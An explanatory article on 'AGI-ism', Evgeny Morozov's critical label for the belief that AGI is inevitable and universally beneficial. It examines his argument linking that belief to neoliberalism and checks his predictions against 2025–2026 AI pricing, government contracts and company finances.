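# AGI-ism: the belief that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, and the argument that this belief is a political ideology

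## What AGI-ism means and where the word came from

AGI-ism is a critic's name for a set of beliefs about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Those who hold these beliefs think that AGI is inevitable, that a safe version would benefit everyone, and that nothing else would do as much for humanity. Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology and politics from Belarus, introduced the word in *The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay published by The New York Times on 30 June 2023. He argued that AGI-ism is a political ideology that grew out of the free-market doctrine its critics call neoliberalism, and that its followers have not noticed the resemblance.

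### The spring of 2023

The essay came out about seven months after the San Francisco company OpenAI released its chatbot, ChatGPT, and Morozov was responding to the events of the previous few months. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not quickly agree to one. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed, and by 5 May the institute had counted 27,565 signatures.

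On 30 May another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, released a much shorter document, a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signatories. These men run three of the companies that train the most capable models, so they were warning about technology they were building themselves. Morozov's explanation was that they think AGI could save the world, and that to them "not using it to save the world seems immoral".

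Altman, meanwhile, told a Senate hearing on 16 May that government intervention would be "critical" (O'Brien, *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*, 2023). The New York Times reported in *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023) that by early June he had discussed the technology with at least 100 members of Congress, and had taken the same message on a 17-city tour on which he met Emmanuel Macron, Rishi Sunak and Ursula von der Leyen. He proposed a new regulatory agency and licences for AI. But Quartz reported that he threatened to stop operating in the EU over its planned AI law, and later backtracked. In Tokyo, near the end of the trip, he told students that he was "quite optimistic" about global cooperation on existential risk, according to Nussey and Bateman of Reuters.

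Morozov called Altman the face of an "A.G.I. lobby" and the tour an effort to charm lawmakers. Marietje Schaake, a Stanford fellow and former member of the European Parliament, voiced a similar worry, telling The New York Times that Altman was a stakeholder as well as an expert.

### The three claims

In Morozov's definition, the builders of AGI are beholden to an ideology that sees "this new technology as inevitable and, in a safe version, as universally beneficial", and they "can think of no better alternatives for fixing humanity and expanding its intelligence". A person can hold any one of these three claims without the others.

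The inevitability claim is that somebody will build AGI whatever any person, company or government chooses. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which Altman wrote in February 2023 and which Morozov cites, makes a weaker claim. Altman wrote that OpenAI did not think it "possible or desirable for society to stop its development forever", which leaves room for delay, and he said that AGI projects would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments. He also wrote "if AGI is successfully created", and allowed that progress "could hit a wall". Morozov partly concedes that the claim falls short of inevitability when he writes elsewhere in his essay that AGI-ism presents AGI as "all but inevitable".

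Altman said that nobody can or should stop AGI permanently because its upside is so great. A great upside is a fair reason for not wanting to stop, but it supports the claim that nobody *can* stop only if somebody will always pursue a benefit that large. Altman did not argue for that assumption in the passage.

The benefit claim, in Morozov's words, is that safe AGI would be "universally beneficial". People often expand this to say that safe AGI would do enough good for everyone to justify its harms, but that is not Morozov's wording. If AGI made most people richer but left some permanently out of work, it would not be universally beneficial, even though its total gains could still exceed its total losses. OpenAI's language is closer to the universal version. Its stated mission is that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and its 2026 plan *Built for broad benefit* refers to "distributing the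 benefits of this technology as widely as possible", which is a more careful promise than the one Morozov attributes to the lobby.

The no-alternative claim is that no other course would do as much for human welfare or intelligence. Morozov quotes Altman, who wrote in 2022 that AGI "is probably necessary for humanity to survive" because our problems seem too big to solve "without better tools". This is close to the claim Morozov describes, although Altman qualifies it with "probably".

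The pause letter shows that people can hold one of these claims without holding the others. In it, the Future of Life Institute and its co-signatories rejected inevitability, writing that society "has hit pause on other technologies" and giving as examples human cloning, changes to the human germline, eugenics and gain-of-function research (experiments that give a pathogen new abilities). But they also wrote that "humanity can enjoy a flourishing future with AI". Somebody else might believe that AGI is unstoppable and dread it. Neither is an AGI-ist in Morozov's full sense, and an argument that refutes one of the three claims may not refute the other two.

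### What counts as AGI

OpenAI alone has used several definitions of AGI. Its charter defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while *Planning for AGI and beyond* described it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans".

A system that works only through a screen might reason better than specialists in law, medicine, mathematics and military strategy, and learn new subjects faster than any student. Most people would call it generally smarter than humans. But it could not lay bricks, lift a patient out of bed or cook dinner, so it would fail the charter's test if jobs like these make up most of the work that people pay for.

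Whether AGI needs a body is one of several points on which definitions split. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, sorted the main definitions by the choices that lie behind them. Some researchers include physical tasks. Wozniak, for example, proposed that a machine should be able to walk into an average American home and make coffee. Others leave such tasks out. Some measure economic value, while others think this slights everything worthwhile that people do without pay. Some care only about results, and others want the machine to think in something like the way people do. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues treat these as choices about what matters, which more engineering will not settle. (Morozov's own illustration was a robot vacuum cleaner that learns to brew coffee and fold laundry, so he seems to have had a body in mind.)

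Altman later conceded some of this. In *Three Observations* he called AGI "a weakly defined term" and described it as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". That is a lower standard than being generally smarter than people. It makes the claim that AGI is inevitable easier to defend, but the claims about its benefits become harder to defend, because a system that only matches people in many fields is a weaker basis for promises about transforming civilisation.

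The question of AGI has become more pressing since 2023, when Morozov wrote that it did not exist yet and that building it was a daunting task that some thought impossible. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that neither man had named a definition or a test. It also reported Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an AI must work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments without written instructions. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% on one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Specialists quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026)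 did not consider the matter settled, and Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, observed that the term's meaning had shifted since its early use in technical papers. The debate has moved from whether anyone can build AGI to whether OpenAI already has. Even if OpenAI has built it, that would not prove AGI was inevitable, because it does not show that nobody could have prevented it.

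### Neoliberalism and "no alternative"

Morozov calls AGI-ism the "bastard child of a much grander ideology", by which he means neoliberalism, the political programme of favouring markets, competition and private provision over public provision. He argues that both are biased towards markets, adaptation and efficiency.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Neoliberalism* (2021) reconstructs the doctrine from the work of the economists Friedrich Hayek, Milton Friedman and James Buchanan, and its version is milder than the one critics attack. These neoliberals wanted capitalist institutions and strong individual liberties, together with a constitutionally limited democracy and a modest welfare state. They accepted social insurance and public goods, and though they distrusted regulators and heavy public spending, they did not promote profit as a way of life. Morozov's neoliberalism, which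 puts efficiency above justice and disregards society, is closer to the critics' picture. AGI-ism even seems to conflict with the scholarly version on one point, because Hayek based his case for freedom on how little anyone knows about what other people need, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to fix humanity through one technology.

Morozov borrows the slogan from Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister from 1979 to 1990. In her *Speech to Conservative Women's Conference* of 21 May 1980, she defended slower growth in earnings as a way to bring down inflation and avoid more unemployment, and said she believed that people "accept there's no real alternative". The line became "there is no alternative", or TINA, and opponents used the acronym as a nickname for her.

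A few minutes later in the same speech, Thatcher asked what the alternative was. She answered that Britain could go on as before, but would get higher taxes, more inflation and more unemployment. She knew the country could do something else, and her point was that everything else would be worse. The slogan leaves out that comparison and makes a recommendation sound like a fact. Altman's "possible or desirable" also joins the question of what is possible to the question of what is desirable, and anyone who wants to dispute his claims has to separate them first.

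### Solutionism

Morozov had been making a related complaint for a decade about what he called solutionism, the habit of recasting social and political problems as ones that a commercial technology can solve. In 2013 he explained the idea at the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, while presenting his book *To Save Everything, Click Here*. His best example was BinCam, a kitchen bin with a smartphone in the lid. Each time the owner shut the bin, the phone photographed the rubbish. Paid freelancers online then judged whether the owner had recycled properly, and the verdict went to the owner's Facebook page, where friends competed for points.

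Morozov granted that such a device might well increase recycling, but the change of motive bothered him. People used to recycle because they thought it right, and with the bin they did it for points. He doubted that someone trained this way would pick up litter in the street, where they would earn no points.

Morozov's 2013 account of solutionism treated the market mainly as a style of incentive. Ten years later he focused on those selling the solutions, and said that "digital neoliberalism" would be an equally fitting name for solutionism. He gives the example of an app that nudges people to take walks. The app does nothing about towns that have no public spaces to walk in, and it makes that failure easier to live with. He sees AGI as the same kind of product, but sold as a solution to any problem.

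### Determinism, ideology and a critic's label

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops along a course that people cannot much alter, and that it shapes society more than society shapes it. The claim that AGI is inevitable applies the first part of this view to AGI. But a person can expect AGI without being a determinist. Someone who thinks that companies and governments will keep choosing to race is forecasting choices, and the forecast should change if the incentives do. The idea that society must adjust to technology appears in a remark by Altman, quoted by Morozov, about being nervous over "the speed with which our institutions can adapt". Morozov asked in reply why institutions should only adapt.

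"Ideology" has a neutral sense and a critical one. In the neutral sense, it means any connected set of political beliefs, such as liberalism or socialism. In the critical sense, which Morozov uses, it means a set of beliefs that serves some group's power and that people hold for reasons other than evidence. It is easy to show that OpenAI gains when lawmakers think AGI is unavoidable, but much harder to show that OpenAI's staff believe it because the company gains. A belief can also serve the powerful and be true. A drug company profits when people think its vaccine works, and the vaccine may work. A writer at Econlib, a free-market website, turned the accusation back on Morozov by calling his essay a "trial balloon" of the kind that comes before a propaganda campaign.

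Few of the people Morozov describes would accept his label, and the same is true of neoliberalism, the ideology from which AGI-ism supposedly descends. In *Neoliberalism*, the political scientists Boas and Gans-Morse reviewed 148 journal articles published between 1990 and 2004 and found that critics of free markets used the word "neoliberalism" often, while scholars who liked markets rarely did. None of the articles focused on the word's meaning. Other critics of the AI industry have coined their own names. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, writes of *The AGI Mythology*. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) go further than Morozov and deny that "AGI" refers to any particular imminent technology.

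Names like these make it easy to imagine that everyone they describe believes the same thing. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who have many criticisms of AGI talk themselves, warn that sceptics risk treating their target as "more homogenous and congruent than it actually is".

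## Morozov's argument and how its predictions have fared

Morozov spent most of his 2023 essay attacking the benefit claim. He dismissed inevitability in a few words and kept his own proposals for the last paragraphs. Set out in steps, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies that need profits are building AGI, and they will own it.
2. Such companies win customers with prices below cost, then raise the prices once the customers depend on them.
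3. Commercial technology tends to make social problems easier to bear, which reduces the pressure on anyone to remove their causes.
4. Hospitals, universities and newspapers do valuable things that nobody measures. AGI will learn from what people do measure, so it will damage these institutions when someone uses it to make them efficient.
5. People owe much of their intelligence to public institutions, and a society that looks to AGI for intelligence will neglect them.
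6. So even a safe AGI would not deliver the benefits its builders promise, and the attempt to build it will make things worse.

The steps about prices, social problems and institutions each rest on one of the three biases that Morozov thinks AGI-ism shares with neoliberalism. His conclusion is about the "quest" for AGI, so his argument does not depend on anyone achieving it.

### The market bias

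The market bias is the assumption that private companies outperform public bodies. Morozov's main example is Uber, which pitched itself to cities as a replacement for public transport. Its fares were implausibly low because investors were covering multibillion-dollar losses, hoping that self-driving cars would soon remove the cost of drivers. The cars did not arrive in time, the investors wanted a return, and Uber raised its fares. People who had come to rely on it instead of the bus were stuck with the higher fares.

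Morozov predicted that AGI would arrive in two phases. The first would be "the charm offensive of heavily subsidized services". The second would be an "ugly retrenchment", in which users and public agencies that had come to depend on the services would pay to make them profitable. OpenAI had already taken billions from Microsoft and had contemplated raising another $100 billion, and he expected its investors to want their money back.

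Morozov's Uber story depends on both a subsidy and the loss of an alternative. A fare rise is only an annoyance in a town that has kept its buses. Morozov does not distinguish between the two conditions, but the difference matters a good deal for government contracts.

He also used Theranos, the start-up that promised to transform health care with a blood test that did not work. To him it showed that AGI "doesn't even have to exist" for institutions to fall for it. A hospital can protect itself against a company like Theranos by checking whether the product works, but that check doesn't help against a company like Uber, whose product works but later goes up in price. Anyone can now try the leading AI models before buying, so the comparison with Theranos has aged worse than the one with Uber.

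In 2024 Morozov broadened his charge. Conffab's *Can AI Break Out of Panglossian Neoliberalism?* (2024) quotes his new name for the creed of venture capitalists and technology executives, "Panglossian neoliberalism", after the philosopher in Voltaire's *Candide* who thinks that this is the best of all possible worlds. By then his main complaint was that the public cannot imagine essential information services outside Silicon Valley, a claim that is much harder to check than a forecast about prices.

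### The adaptation bias

Morozov uses "adaptation bias" to mean a preference for adjusting to reality over changing it. His example is a 2017 venture in Chicago that offered rewards to riders who avoided peak times on one of the city's subway lines. He wrote that its creators tried to change riders' behavior because they thought structural changes, such as more public funding, were too difficult. In his view, Chicagoans would learn to live with failing infrastructure that the city should have repaired.

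The example may support his argument less than he thinks. The account he links to describes a rebate that helped Red Line commuters avoid "Wrigley crowds", an apparent reference to the baseball stadium Wrigley Field. If baseball games caused the crowding, better funding is not the obvious solution, because the extra trains needed for the busiest evenings would sit idle for most of the year. Paying some riders to travel an hour later could be the better policy even in a city with plenty of money.

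His general point is that relief takes away the pressure for a cure. That can happen, but it is a claim about what people do after they get relief, and he gave no evidence for it. For Chicago, he would have had to show that the city spent less on the line than it would have without the rebate. His point fits some of the uses of AI he listed, such as a chatbot that keeps a lonely person company, which, as he said, leaves the causes of loneliness alone. It does not fit a vaccine that AI helps to design and that stops a pandemic from starting.

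### The efficiency bias

Morozov traced the habit of putting efficiency above social concerns to *The Problem of Social Cost*, a 1960 article by the economist Ronald Coase. According to Morozov, Coase argued that a polluting factory and its victims should bargain over compensation instead of going to court, because lawsuits get in the way of business.

Suppose a factory's smoke does $100,000 of damage a year to the laundry next door, and a filter would cost $60,000 a year. If the laundry has a legal right to clean air, the factory will buy the filter, since paying for the damage would cost more. If the factory has a right to pollute, the laundry will offer it between $60,000 and $100,000 a year to install one. By Coase's reasoning, the factory installs the filter in both cases, as long as bargaining costs nothing.

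Coase knew that bargaining is not free, especially when a factory has thousands of victims, and he discussed at length how courts should assign rights when it is costly. So Morozov's summary is unfair to him. But it contains a good objection. Both outcomes are equally efficient, and in one of them the victim pays the polluter. Someone who looks only at efficiency cannot see what is wrong with that. (Morozov's next example has a smaller slip. He describes carbon taxes as a scheme for buying credits, which is emissions trading, a different policy.)

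He then turned to institutions already under this pressure. Doctors complain that hospitals favour profitable elective surgery over emergency care, and academics complain that teaching has become a commodity. Yet universities still run a Renaissance history class for a handful of students, and newspapers still print an article on corruption in a faraway country that a dozen people will read. The rest of the institution subsidises them. Morozov feared that an AGI told to "fix" a university would behave like a ruthless consultant and cut the class, because its training data would include the university's annual reports, which rarely record why such a class matters.

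Morozov wrote that the performance of services like ChatGPT is "by design, a refusal to grasp reality at a deeper level". In his account, older AI systems needed someone like Newton to explain why apples fall, whereas newer ones learn to predict the next fall from millions of falling apples.

A system that learns by prediction can still learn the explanation. An apple takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre and 1.01 seconds to fall five. A system that drew a straight line through those two results would predict 4.5 seconds for a fall of 30 metres. One that had learned that the time grows with the square root of the height would predict about 2.5 seconds, which is correct if air resistance is ignored. Both systems do well on the falls they learned from, so telling them apart requires testing them on a height that was not in their training data.

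The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark is a test of this kind because it uses unfamiliar environments, and a system that could only repeat surface patterns would score far lower on it than GPT-6 Astra did. Some critics had anticipated the problem. An essay from a December 2024 Boston Review forum, reprinted on the Brian Eno site More Dark Than Shark, described the old position that AI would never succeed as "in crisis", since generative AI works on principles very different from those that philosophical sceptics had attacked.

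Morozov could drop the technical claim and keep his worry about hospitals. Even a very intelligent newcomer would misunderstand a hospital after seeing only its accounts, but developers train models on more than accounts. The training text includes the Hippocratic oath and newspaper articles like those Morozov cited for the complaints of doctors and academics. A model can correctly describe what a hospital is for and still close the emergency ward if the managers who bought it have told it to raise the margin, but the closure would then result from their instructions.

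### Intelligence and institutions

Morozov also argued that policies and institutions produce intelligence as much as genes do. It is easier to be smart on a fellowship at the Library of Congress than while working several jobs in a town with no bookshop. He thinks the AGI lobby unwittingly agrees with Thatcher that there is "no such thing as society", because it treats intelligence as something that happens inside individual heads.

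Few people would deny this. The trouble comes with his next step, where he predicted that AGI-ism would leave society with fewer libraries and scholarships. He made the prediction conditional: *if* AGI-ism "really is neoliberalism by other means", we should expect such institutions to shrink. But whether AGI-ism is neoliberalism is what the essay was supposed to establish, so the prediction cannot also count as support for it. A reader who doubts the family resemblance has no reason here to expect library closures. (Morozov wanted governments to fund culture and education on the scale of the Manhattan Project, a proposal that stands or falls separately.)

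### Whose biases are they?

If Morozov is right that the belief in beneficial AGI serves the companies building it, that is a reason to give less weight to what those companies tell us. Suppose there is a 95% chance that Altman would praise AGI's benefits if they were real, and a 90% chance if they were not. Hearing the praise should then move a listener who began at even odds to about 51%. His testimony is nearly worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make the benefits less likely. To push the figure below 50%, Morozov needs evidence about AGI or the firms that sell it, and that evidence has to come from his examples of Uber, Theranos and the Chicago subway.

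Those examples are about companies and their owners. Morozov claimed in a section heading that AGI "will never overcome the market's demands for profit", but only the firm running the model needs to make a profit. If a government owned the same model and paid for it out of taxes, there would be no investors to repay, and the argument about retrenchment would lose its main premise.

Public ownership would do less to correct the other two biases. A public transport authority owns the Chicago subway, yet Morozov still uses the city as his example of adaptation. Governments can also run hospitals by numerical targets. So a publicly owned AGI could still lead to the closure of the Renaissance history class.

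A publicly owned AI service would still cost money, and someone would have to pay for it even if it were free to use. The US government used to provide USAi, its AI platform for federal employees, to agencies for free. It began charging them in September 2026 (Will, 2026, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*), although no venture capitalists were demanding a return on the platform.

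The state may also not be much of a counterweight. The AI Now Institute describes the US government under both Biden and Trump as the "chief enabler" of American AI firms in their race, willing to help them through investment, executive authority and a lack of regulation. A state that wanted to win that race could own an AGI and still hold all three beliefs that Morozov attacks.

### Donway's defence of markets

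In a reply for Econlib, Walter Donway called Morozov's essay a "trial balloon." He thinks its real target is capitalism and that it is hardly about AI. He called the belief that a safe technology will benefit everyone the "overwhelming verdict" on technology since the Enlightenment, and compared dissenters to the Luddites who smashed machines in the cotton and wool mills.

Donway mainly objected that Morozov judged an economic system by a few start-ups from the past decade or two, most of them selling something new or merely promised. Private enterprise, Donway wrote, has also supplied transport by land, sea and air, the best food supply in history, medicines that lengthened lives, and housing and manufactured goods at a standard no earlier society reached. If he is right, markets can transform things as well as make small fixes. He also rejected the charge that neoliberalism caused the 2008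 financial crisis. He blamed the government's expansion of the money supply, which kept interest rates very low, and the government-sponsored agencies that bought up mortgage-backed securities.

Donway also argued that in a free market no company has "any power to force any technology on our public institutions", because it can only offer a product at a price. He said that people under capitalism pursue their own goals, so saving the world is not the system's purpose and it cannot fail at it. He saw no evidence that AI developers are more neoliberal than other businesspeople, and noted that people more often accuse Silicon Valley of being too cosy with politicians.

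The objection about sampling is a good one. Morozov is right to list Tesla among the companies that did not save the world, but a company can do a lot of good without saving the world. Donway's list is also selective. He credits private enterprise with housing the nation a few paragraphs after blaming government-sponsored agencies for the flood of money into mortgages, so by his own account the state was heavily involved. Nearly everything on his list is something that customers want and can pay for. He does not discuss Morozov's harder cases, where few people pay, such as the class with a handful of students.

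Donway is right about force, but that doesn't answer the argument. Nobody forced a town to replace its buses with Uber. A buyer can become dependent through a series of voluntary, sensible purchases, each a bargain at the time. Competition would have been a better answer. A supplier can exploit its customers only if they have nowhere else to go, and several companies now sell AI models of similar quality. Whether that competition protects customers depends on prices.

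### What happened to prices

The subsidy phase has arrived. Megalaa, Kan and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI*, call AI subscriptions "highly subsidized". Their firm, SemiAnalysis, had calculated in June 2026 that a subscriber on a $200 plan for Claude, Anthropic's model, could use $8,000 worth of tokens, the fragments of text that developers count to measure a model's usage. Anthropic would charge $8,000 to a customer who paid by the token, so its own costs are presumably lower. Still, subscriptions bring in only about 10% of its revenue and can take up over 40% of the computing power it uses to run its models.

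Then, in the spring of 2026, several companies began to pull back. 极客公园's *为什么AI服务订阅制，注定会走向消亡？* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark on why AI subscriptions are bound to disappear, describes the sequence. On 2 April OpenAI switched billing for its coding agent, Codex, from per message to per token. GitHub finished a similar change to its coding assistant, Copilot, on 1 June, after which a $10 monthly plan came with $10 of credit. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its strongest public model, and announced that subscribers would need to buy extra credits to use it after 22 June. One developer on a $100 monthly plan found that a single coding session used nearly $100 worth of tokens.

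OpenAI later halved the usage included in its $200 plan. When it merged the limits on ChatGPT and Codex, TechRadar quoted annoyed subscribers in its headline, *'Worst decision ever by OpenAI'*. Cuts like these make subscribers pay more for the same usage without changing the advertised price, and they can be hard to spot. Megalaa and colleagues point out that a developer can change its limits silently by altering how many credits each task uses.

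This looks like the retrenchment Morozov predicted, but prices were falling elsewhere. In June 2026 Google cut its entry-level plan from $7.99 to $4.99 a month, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026), and OpenAI was considering large reductions. Nolan (2026), citing company filings in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that Anthropic lost about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters to price reductions and contractual discounts. Anthropic also dropped several planned cuts to what its subscriptions offered, because OpenAI was winning customers with more generous limits. Subscribers seem to have kept access to Fable, since Megalaa and colleagues described subscription meters for it in October.

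The cost per task is harder to track than the cost per month. At launch, Fable 5 cost $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, twice as much as Anthropic's previous flagship, Opus 4.8. A job that read a million tokens and wrote 200,000 would cost $20 on Fable and $10 on Opus. But if Fable needed only half as many tokens, the job would cost the same on both, and if Fable succeeded where Opus failed, the customer might be glad to pay double.

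Heavy users, especially programmers who run agents for hours, have experienced something like the second phase of Morozov's forecast, while people who ask a chatbot a few questions a day have experienced the opposite. Competition has had some of the effect that defenders of markets would expect, at least while investors are still willing to fund it.

### Government contracts

Morozov was most worried about public bodies. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for US federal agencies, agreed deals with three AI companies under a programme called OneGov. OpenAI and Anthropic each charged $1 per agency for a year, and Google charged 47 cents, according to Token Runner's *A Dollar a Year* (2026). These deals are a very clear example of a charm offensive. By the GSA's count, they now reach about 3.5 million federal staff.

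All three prices expired in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI replaced its flat fee with a charge based on use (Robles 2026, *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI*), under a new deal that runs through 2028 (Will 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). Anthropic made much the same change a few weeks later (Wilkinson 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Google instead extended its deal again in November (Will 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

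| Supplier | Price from August 2025 | What came next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | 50% off the price of tokens |
| Anthropic | $1 per agency | 40% off the price of tokens |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | A further extension |

GSA presents the new terms as discounts, and they are below list prices, but they are a steep rise from the year before. An agency that uses $1 million worth of OpenAI's tokens a year will now pay $500,000, up from $1 if the earlier flat fee covered the same amount of use. Robles (2026) reported in *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI* that GSA put the savings from OneGov at more than $1.6 billion by August 2026. GSA had calculated an earlier total of $1.4 billion just by comparing what agencies paid with list prices, and nobody had audited the result. Savings calculated this way also roughly indicate how much more agencies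 would owe if the discounts stopped and they kept using the same products.

Morozov's prediction about pricing has fared well. Two of the three suppliers did what he said such companies would do, in little more than a year. The evidence for dependence is weaker. Agencies have access to ChatGPT, but that doesn't show they are unable to work without it, and the new terms leave them some protection. Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026) lists a review after one year, "most-favored pricing protections" and no minimum order, so an agency that dislikes the bill can stop using the product. It could also move to Google or Anthropic, whereas the town in the Uber story had no similar company to switch to.

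Staffing is worth watching because an agency that has let its clerks go can't cancel its AI contract without finding another AI supplier. Next to Robles's report, the trade publication Nextgov/FCW ran a headline about the Trump administration's hope that AI can "mitigate staffing losses". If agencies fill the gaps that way, they will depend on a supplier, like the town without buses. State, local and tribal governments can also buy on OpenAI's new terms, so the town could come to depend on an AI supplier too.

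### Who repays the investors?

Morozov described AI companies as unprofitable firms "burning investors' billions". OpenAI has gone on fitting the description, on a scale he could not have expected. Its revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). It spent $34 billion in 2025, as Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, reported, or about $93 million a day. Morozov had thought it striking that ChatGPT might cost $700,000 a day to run. (His figure covered one product and the newer one covers the whole company, but the gap is still enormous.)

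OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost 50% more than in the second. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, put its adjusted operating loss for the quarter at $10.9 billion, so on that measure it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. At the end of November its annualized revenue was $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and 20% below what the company had hoped for, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. Landymore puts the third-quarter operating loss at $13.5 billion, presumably because he includes costs that the adjusted figure leaves out.

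OpenAI was also struggling to complete a $20 billion round of fundraising. It expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and has promised to spend $750 billion on computing through 2030, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). The computing commitment equals 15 years of revenue at the present rate.

One of OpenAI's responses has been advertising, which Morozov did not foresee. The company began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, although Altman had once called the idea "unsettling" and said it would be a last resort, as Landymore (2026) recalled in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*. By August the ads were generating revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. For users who pay nothing, the retrenchment may take the form of ads.

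Anthropic is a harder case for Morozov. It earned $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and reported a net loss of $104 billion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026). The loss came mostly from accounting rules. Anthropic had raised money by issuing notes that convert into shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the notes, and it had to record the increase as a loss even though no cash had left its accounts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the company profitable and cites a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year.

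Anthropic's day-to-day business comes close to breaking even. Nolan reports an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, when revenue was $17 billion. The third-quarter costs included $2 billion in non-cash charges for a scheme that matches employees' charitable donations. Anthropic also paid heavily for computing power on short contracts. Its revenue is not strictly comparable with OpenAI's, because Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners and OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. A company close to breaking even can repay its investors without the "aggressive price hikes" that Morozov expected, and Anthropic reached this point while some of its prices were falling.

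That could change, because Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, most of it on computing and infrastructure. At its third-quarter rate, it would need 13 years to bring in that much revenue. Its plans make sense only if revenue keeps growing fast or investors keep funding it.

For now they are supplying it. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.34 billion, the most any company has ever raised in an initial public offering. The shares were priced at $83, opened at $111.50, and then fell to around $100. The listing matters to Morozov's argument because early investors can eventually recover their money by selling shares to other investors, long before the money has to come from customers. But the new shareholders will also want a return, so the listing postpones the problem and spreads it among more people.

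The same is true of the companies that build the data centres. In March 2026, Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). By October, their plans for the year totalled up to about $740 billion, based on figures published by Fortune. Much of the money is borrowed. The largest technology firms will more than double their bond sales for AI to over $305 billion in 2026, around 8% of all bonds issued by companies with sound credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

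The Bank of England published that estimate on 26 November. Its Financial Policy Committee warned at the same time, in the *Financial Stability Report* (2026), that the financing of AI was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for instance, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. Each firm's results then depend on the other's. The committee thought it increasingly likely that stress in one area would spread to others, but it also credited AI investment with supporting global growth and found that spillovers between markets had been limited so far.

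Morozov expected "overdependent users and agencies" to suffer if AI disappointed. The Bank is worried about investors and lenders, whom he expected to squeeze those users and agencies. If AI revenue falls short, shareholders will probably lose money first, then bondholders, and some of the losses could reach people who have never paid for AI.

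## The alternatives that critics say are pushed aside

Morozov wrote in 2023 that AGI-ism "distracts from finding better ways to augment intelligence", meaning that a society fixed on AGI misses out on something better. This criticism would stand even if AI stayed cheap and all its investors made money. It is his answer to the claim that there is no alternative, and it works only if a better alternative exists or somebody could build one.

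### What displacement would mean

AGI displaces an alternative if the alternative would have done better without it. In *A Real Political Economy of Technology*, the Cornell historian Aaron Benanav describes a socialist economy he has designed, where boards of elected representatives and experts allocate investment funds, measured in points. In his example, a school district wants 20 to 30 million points to fund an AI application for its curriculum, including the hardware and staff to run it. The whole education sector has 100 million to invest that year, so if the board agrees, everyone else in education has to share what is left.

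Skilled people are scarce in the same way, since a professor who joins an AI company stops teaching. Critics also worry about losses that don't appear in a budget. Lawmakers may debate how to make AGI safe without debating whether anyone should build it. Morozov thought a proposed "Manhattan Project for A.I. Safety" had this flaw because it took AGI for granted. People may also stop imagining other designs, and so not ask for them.

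Morozov's 2024 essay on "Panglossian neoliberalism" is about this loss of imagination. In the passage that Conffab reproduces, he wrote that his older terms, such as "techno-solutionism", no longer described the industry's grip on how we picture institutions and infrastructure. He complained that anyone who suggests that something other than the market could provide digital services is told they want to bring back central planning or Minitel, the French information terminals that predate the web. His main example was a manifesto in which the investor Marc Andreessen called free markets "the most effective way to organize a technological economy".

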